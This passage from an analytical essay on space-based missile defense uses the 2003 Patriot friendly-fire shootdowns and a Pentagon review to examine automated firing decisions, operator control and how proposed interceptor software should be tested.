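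A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. The software used very broad criteria, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the threat Iraq posed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. Their training had emphasized reacting quickly and trusting the system. The board also found that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

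A satellite launcher could be shot down through a similar combination of failures. A missing launch notice would leave it unprotected, just as the silent transponder left the Tornado unprotected. Broad criteria make sense when designers fear missing a new weapon, but they also include more harmless objects. Extra seconds might have saved the Tornado, but a boost-phase defense needs more interceptors to be able to wait that long.

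Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. On April 2, a battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and headquarters told the crew to bring the launchers to ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

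Arming a boost-phase defense only during an alert could fail in the same way. Officials might arm it as a precaution while the software was already tracking a rocket it had misclassified. The standing order should therefore require a new assessment of any rocket already in flight when the system is armed, and should distinguish preparing to fire from permission to fire.

In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight confirmed intercepts and one probable. But the board found that electronic identification had worked poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and that crews followed a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft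 flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

The board recommended better identification, better data sharing and more operator control. The first two would also help a boost-phase defense. More operator control is hard to provide, since even a crew with a minute to decide accepted the computer's mistake. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued that people are bad at watching an automated system for long periods and then intervening within seconds. An officer supervising orbital interceptors would have to do this in less time than the Patriot crew had.

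### The case for better sensors and software

Supporters of space-based interceptors think modern technology can make the firing decision faster and more reliable. Lockheed Martin's *Extending the Shield Upward* (2026) describes a system in which warning satellites alert the defense within seconds of launch. Once sensors "verify the signature," a satellite releases an interceptor, which corrects its course in flight. Todd Stevens, a company vice president, calls the boost phase "the clearest shot for the defense." The company plans to demonstrate the interceptor in future tests.

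Lair and colleagues cite a 2003 argument by the physicist Gregory Canavan that faster successors to the SBIRS warning satellites could allow interceptors to launch after 30 seconds instead of 45. If the defense still waited until 75 seconds, it would gain 15 more seconds to study the rocket. It could then apply more of the conditions in the standing order without adding interceptors.

But the company's account leaves out what the sensors would verify. Even if a satellite detects ignition immediately, a solid-fuel missile takes a minute to drop its first stage.

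Golden Dome officials emphasize command and control, the software and communications that turn sensor data into a firing decision. General Guetlein has called it the program's "secret sauce," and nine companies are helping to develop it. According to DefenseScoop, the program had held two large tests by late August 2026, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Gibson said the tests covered longer distances than any the military had previously held of software and data links.

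These tests are useful, because a defense that cannot pass data quickly will have no time to decide. But a working link can still carry a wrong classification. The White Sands range itself, at about 160 km long, is too small for a realistic ICBM boost phase, since a solid-fuel ICBM burns out more than 500 km from its launch site. The program could have added simulated missiles or data from launches elsewhere, but officials have not said whether it also added any harmless rockets.

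Early claims of success also deserve some caution. Lamb says there is no clear evidence that Patriot intercepted even one Scud missile in the 1991 Gulf War, although President George H. W. Bush called its performance there proof that missile defense works.

Gibson said the next tests would be "bigger and more complex," if Congress provides the money, and that the program wants to "learn where failure is." To find where the firing rule fails, it would be best to test it on the launches most likely to cause mistakes, such as a satellite launcher outside its window, a new solid-fuel rocket and an unannounced missile test at full range. The program could publish how often the software would have fired at recordings or simulations of these launches. The testers should also combine a missing notice and a failed sensor in the same trial, since it took several failures at once to bring down the Tornado.
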